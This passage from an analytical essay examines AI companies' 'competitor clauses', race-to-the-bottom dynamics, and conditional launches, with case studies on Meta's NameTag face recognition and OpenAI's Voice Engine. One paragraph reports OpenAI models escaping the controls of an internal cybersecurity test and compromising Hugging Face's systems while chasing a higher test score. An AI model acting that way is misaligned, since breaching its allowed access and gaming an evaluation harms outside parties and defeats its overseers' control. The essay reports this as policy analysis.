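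The rival's safeguards are harder to judge because outsiders cannot see all of them and because two developers may get equally good results with different methods. Williams and colleagues find that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to compare them reliably with a rival's. Having several competitors makes a mistake more likely. If a company has five equally careful rivals and a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging each one careless, it has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one false reason to relax its own safeguards (1 − 0.9⁵).

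The effect of relaxing a safeguard on total risk depends on the kind of harm. To argue that it won't increase deliberate misuse, the company has to show that misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. With accidents, as the photo-app example shows, removing a safeguard exposes the company's own users to harm they would otherwise have avoided, even if the rival's product is just as unsafe.

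The argument for matching is weakest for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent, almost double the chance with one model. Williams and colleagues add that uncontrolled models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

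A model can also cause this kind of harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped the controls around an internal cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they were trying to score higher on the test. A competitor's weaker public safeguards would not have justified relaxing the controls on that test.

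Even with perfect information, a company would have to decide how large an increase in risk is acceptable. OpenAI's clause refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's former clause to a "small" one, but neither gives a number.

### How standards fall

Competitor clauses can start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers each block 90 percent of harmful requests, and each may relax its safeguards as long as they stay stricter than the weakest competitor's. If one drops to 50 percent, the other two can drop to 51 percent without breaking the rule.

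The race can also begin with a mistake. If the first developer wrongly believes that the second blocks only 60 percent, it may reduce its own safeguards to 65 percent. The second, which was blocking 90 percent, can then cite a competitor whose safeguards really are weaker and drop to 66 percent. Standards have fallen by about a quarter, although neither developer intended to be careless.

Lawfare describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperation but each company believes it is better off not cooperating. Each may also believe it is more careful than the others and should therefore keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no leading developer paused. Lawfare argues that this was because none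 could be confident the others would follow.

Standards may instead erode gradually, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic. Each company reduces its safeguards by an amount that looks minor on its own, and the increases in risk add up, as they did with the ten successive products in the earlier example. The public is less likely to notice this than a sudden collapse. Companies' commitments can erode the same way. Within 13 months, Anthropic went from excluding competitors' models to counting them, and 16 months later it dropped its commitment to pause. It gave reasons each time, and its latest policy requires more disclosure, but in 2023 it probably would not have accepted both changes at once.

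### Preventing the race

OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival slows the race to weaken safeguards but does not stop it, because OpenAI does not specify how much stricter it will be. Blocking 51 percent of harmful requests when a rival blocks 50 percent would keep the promise. A company can fix this by also setting a minimum that applies regardless of what rivals do, such as always blocking at least 80 percent.

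Public notice lets outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, and it works best before the change takes effect. In the example of the mistaken developer, the second company could have corrected the 60 percent figure if the first had published it in advance. But misusers may also learn from the notice which model is easiest to abuse, and other companies may treat it as a reason to relax. Notice is also due only once a company admits that the rule applies. Anthropic's additional disclosures, for example, depend on its own judgement that the industry's risk is high and that its case relies partly on comparison with other developers.

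Outside assessors can check some of these judgements. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. Assessors at one company cannot see a rival's safeguards, so they can confirm only their host's side of the comparison. If two companies admitted the same assessor, that assessor could report which had the stronger protections without revealing how either set worked.

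A ceiling on total risk would address gradual erosion more directly, but no single company can measure the total or enforce the limit. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune.

Minimum legal standards are easier to enforce than a ceiling because a regulator can check one company at a time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. OpenAI also favours combining agreements among developers with government action. Such rules would leave no careless domestic competitor to match, but they would do less about foreign developers or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

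Amodei also believes that competition can raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its best practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But if Amodei is right about recruitment, a company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival also gives up a way to get the rival to improve.

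Companies took costly precautions in 2026 without waiting for every competitor to do the same. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. These steps show that a competitor's lower standards do not force a company to lower its own immediately. They do not prove that a company would hold back for years while a rival took its customers, because they were voluntary and mostly short, and OpenAI acted after a serious incident of its own.

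The photo app's company could use that time to report the rival's unfiltered button to a regulator or an app store, and cite its own filter as evidence that such protection is feasible.

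## Launching with conditions and checking the estimate afterwards

A company that finds a feature too risky, or can't tell how risky it is, can still offer less of it, offer it to fewer people, or make it harder to misuse. Each of these conditions mainly reduces one part of the risk, so the company should choose the ones that reduce the largest part of its estimate.

### Matching conditions to risks

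| Condition | Part of the risk it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Added friction, such as a small payment or a waiting period | New misusers | Also puts off honest users |
| Off until the user turns it on | Incidental harm | Anyone planning misuse will turn it on |
| Private results and a daily limit per account | Scale | Users can publish results themselves or open more accounts |
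| Identity checks and logs | Existing misusers | They may return to their old tools, and logs are sensitive |
| Access for a small, vetted group | All of these, for as long as it lasts | Results may not apply to the general public |

In the voice-cloning example, turning the button off by default prevented most of the extra cases but none of the extra frauds by experienced criminals, which caused most of the losses. An identity check would do roughly the opposite. A company might therefore start with the identity check if it cares most about losses, or change the default if it cares most about the number of people harmed.

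An identity check may send an experienced fraudster back to older software, but logs can help police find one who keeps using the product. Logs also record what innocent users did, so the company should decide before launch how long to keep them and who may read them.

Some conditions depend on others. A limit of three edits a day is easy to evade if one person can open ten accounts, so it usually needs an identity check too.

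### What a company can take back

If the conditions prove too weak, the company may need to withdraw the feature. It can switch the feature off for everyone at once if every use goes through its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. An update can remove software inside a phone app, but only from phones that install the update.

A company can sometimes disable hardware too. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera*, reports that Meta shut off the cameras in smart glasses whose owners had drilled out the light that shows when the glasses are recording. Meta said these made up fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses it had ever sold.

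A feature is harder to withdraw once people rely on it. Facebook began recognising faces in users' photographs in 2010, and EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, complains that regulators and campaigners needed a decade to end the practice. Meta shut the system down in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates. By then over a third of Facebook's daily users had turned it on, and the shutdown removed people's names from the automatic photo descriptions for blind users. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for subscribers within days.

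A company can keep this cost down by calling the first release a trial, giving it an end date, and not building other products on it until the results are in.

### Face recognition in smart glasses

Meta's plans for its camera glasses are a hard case because other tools could already identify strangers. Search sites such as PimEyes match a photo of a face to other online pictures of the same person, which often lead to a name. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to such sites, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). Their program picked faces out of the video, searched for them, and used a language model and public records to find names and addresses. The students did not release the code.

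Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical and ethical problems. It later returned to the idea under the name NameTag. *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* (Hill, Huang and Isaac, 2026) reports that an internal document from May 2025 described releasing the feature first to people at a conference for the blind and then to the general public. The conference release did not happen. In a passage that Siegler quotes from the same document, Meta acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". An internal memo also recommended launching at a time of political turmoil, when critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

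These plans became public in February 2026, and EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission the same day to keep the feature off the market. In April, 75 organisations urged Meta to abandon it. On 4 June, Wired reported that the app for the glasses already contained working but inactive code for NameTag, which Meta had not released as a feature. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code dates from January and the app is on 50 million phones. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* describes how a researcher added a face by hand in a testing mode and got the alert "Person recognized" when that face appeared again.

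Meta removed nearly all the NameTag code on 5 June. It could do so quickly partly because no customer had ever used the feature. Meta told Engadget that it had only been exploring the idea and was "not building a central face database" (*Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*, 2026). According to EFF, a digital-rights group that had checked the code, Meta would not tell Wired whether NameTag might return. Meta has announced no launch date, but in August *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported on a patent for a system that would recognise the guests at a party and assemble a highlight reel.

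### The arguments over NameTag

Supporters of facial recognition in Meta's smart glasses first point to its use for people who cannot see who is in the room. Even three senators who wrote to Meta in March to question the plan accepted that blind users might benefit, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also sees a use for people who forget names at parties. *Meta Thinks It Can Convince You That Smart Glasses Need Facial Recognition* (Pero, 2026) describes an interview in which Bosworth said that the glasses would recognise only people the wearer had already met, using encrypted data on the wearer's own device.

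The availability argument appears most clearly in the debate over the camera. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, writes that bad actors "could just as easily livestream from their phones" without a warning light, and that existing recording laws can cover glasses too. Bosworth makes a similar comparison and blames a small number of bad actors. Constantin replies that people can see a raised phone and react to it, whereas recording with glasses looks like nothing at all.

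Opponents of NameTag fear that wearers would use it to stalk, harass or expose people, such as patients leaving a clinic or worshippers at a mosque. EPIC adds that Meta might track the people its customers see, even if it limited which names each wearer received. The senators estimate that one wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day, with no practical way for those people to consent or even know.

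Part of this disagreement is about which product Meta would launch. Bosworth describes a memory aid for acquaintances, but Particle.news' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray‑Ban Smart Glasses* lists earlier proposals that included recognising people with public Instagram accounts, which would cover many strangers. The code Wired found could also save pictures of faces it did not recognise for later processing, which is hard to reconcile with a tool meant only for people the wearer has met.

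### What changes when recognition is instant, worn and unnoticed

Reviewers should compare how much effort it takes to identify a stranger with NameTag and with a search site. Someone using PimEyes has to choose a stranger, get a clear photograph, upload it and follow the results to a name. If that takes five minutes, identifying 1,000 passers-by takes about 83 hours. Glasses that recognised strangers could identify that many during a walk through town, and the wearer would not have to choose anyone. Much of the added harm would therefore come from people who would never have bothered to search.

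The students' system removed most of this work in 2024, but ordinary buyers would have had to build it themselves, so it was not an alternative for them. Coding agents have since made building one much easier. Reviewers should have a few people without programming experience try to build a similar system, using only volunteers' faces, rather than rely on a two-year-old demonstration.

Smart glasses also make recording harder to notice. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports a survey by the German non-profit HateAid in which 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Meta has programmed the glasses to stop recording when something covers the light, but Constantin reports that a $2 sticker gets around this. Kimery (2026),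 in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, found that the AI can analyse the wearer's surroundings without turning on the light, so even a working light may not alert people nearby.

A search site can identify a stranger, a phone can film one, and ordinary camera glasses can do so without the person noticing. No single one of these products does all three, so citing them together repeats the mistake made with the metal hip implant.

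The number of false matches also depends on how many faces are stored. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A wearer who passes 1,000 people a day and has stored 200 acquaintances makes 200,000 comparisons a day and gets a wrong name about once every five days. Seven million wearers, roughly the number of pairs Constantin says Meta sold in a year, would get 1.4 million wrong names a day. If the software instead compared each face with 100 million public accounts, it would produce about 100 false matches for every person the wearer passed. A company could reduce these errors by requiring closer matches, but the software would then miss more correct matches.

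The narrow version that Bosworth describes is therefore much easier to defend. A sighted wearer can usually recognise people they have met, so the feature adds little for a sighted stalker and a great deal for a blind user. Reasonable conditions would be that the glasses store a face only after its owner agrees, delete unrecognised faces at once, keep all face data away from Meta, and give a signal that bystanders understand. Requiring consent would make the glasses less useful to blind wearers, but it would prevent wearers from telling the glasses to remember someone who hasn't agreed, which Bosworth's description allows. The version that names strangers would need far stronger evidence to justify it and more protection than a warning light.

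Starting with blind users makes sense if the company wants to learn whether the feature helps them. But the company would learn little about misuse by the general public, because the people most likely to misuse the glasses would not be in the trial.

European authorities are already responding to the glasses Meta has sold. In October 2026 the EU's data protection board called for "clear warnings" during recording, according to Digital Journal's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording* (2026). Soares adds that the board does not let makers pass their legal duties on to wearers, which weakens the defence that a few bad actors are to blame. In November Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales and order changes to existing glasses. The court is expected to rule by 24 December.

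### OpenAI and Voice Engine

OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. When it announced the model in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, including a health system that used an old recording to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech. Rivals such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning to the public, and in January voters in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. OpenAI could have argued that a general launch would add very little risk.

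The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their users clone voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace its origin and monitored how partners used the model. These conditions kept much of the benefit for patients while excluding nearly everyone who might have attempted fraud on impulse.

A year later, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine widely, but its restraint had not made rivals equally careful. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. OpenAI later let approved business customers create custom voices if they supplied a recording of the speaker's consent.

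Nobody can say how many frauds the limited preview prevented, because no comparable group of people received the full product. Experienced fraudsters were probably not hindered, since they could use ElevenLabs or another service. The preview would have reduced fraud mainly among people who had ChatGPT on their phones and had never looked for a voice-cloning service. OpenAI's caution also left customers to its rivals for at least a year, and some people who had lost their voices had to wait or use a product with weaker safeguards.

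### Learning from a launch

A staggered launch that keeps some regions as a comparison group can supply the evidence that Voice Engine's preview could not. The company should expand to more regions only if the results stay within its limits. Before the first stage, it should write down what it will measure, how long the stage will last and what result it expects for each group of misusers. Otherwise it can search through dozens of measures afterwards and report the one that improved.

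Small launch stages can easily miss rare harms. To show with 95 percent confidence that the voice-cloning button accidentally harms no more than one user in 200,000 each year, the company would need about 600,000 users to go a year without any accidental harm.

The company also needs a trigger, a result that leads to withdrawal without further debate. In the photo app's six-month trial, each half of the country would normally have 2,500 fakes, and the company expects the button to add 250 in the half where it launches. It will withdraw the button if the launch regions have at least 400 more fakes than the others. If fakes occur independently and researchers can count them all, the company has about a 2 percent chance of withdrawing a button that adds the expected 250 fakes, and about a 91 percent chance of withdrawing one that adds 500.

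If only one fake in ten is reported, the equivalent trigger is 40 reports. The chance of a needless withdrawal rises to about 26 percent, and the chance of detecting the more harmful button falls to 67 percent. Paying schools and helplines to keep better records may therefore be more useful than arguing over the exact trigger.

Some harms require a faster trigger. When Grok's output surged on X, an automatic pause at twice the normal volume would probably have stopped the feature within a day or two, about a week before X restricted it. One named person should have authority to stop a feature at any hour, and it should stay off until someone explains what went wrong.

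Complaints are a poor measure of harm when victims don't know what happened to them. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares that the first hurdle is "Do you know that you are filmed?" A maker of face-recognition glasses might receive almost no complaints even if wearers often identified strangers. It would have to look for harm directly, for example by paying testers to try to misuse the glasses on volunteers.

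The company should also set a date, perhaps a year after launch, to update the current baseline while keeping the fixed one, because the marginal risk can change even if the feature does not. Existing misusers make 3,000 fakes a year with the photo app's button that they would otherwise make with older tools. If regulators removed those tools, the button's marginal risk could rise from 1,000 fakes a year to as many as 4,000.

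### Signs of a weak assessment

A reviewer should question an assessment that has any of these faults, although its conclusion may still be right:

- It does not name or date the baseline, or it changes the baseline from one result to the next.
- Nobody like the expected users has tried the alternative.
- It combines the best properties of several alternatives into one that nobody can obtain.
- All its results come from experts, paid volunteers or other determined users.
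- It gives no figure for new misusers, not even a range.
- It leaves out accidents and people who never use the product, such as those in the photographs.
- It reports a percentage increase without the number of cases.
- It counts the whole benefit of the feature but only the marginal harm.
- It finds "no significant difference" without saying how large a difference the test could have detected.
- It relies on safeguards that will not be working on launch day.
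- The company's advertisements promise something new, while the assessment finds that the feature adds nothing.
- No result after launch would lead the company to withdraw the feature.
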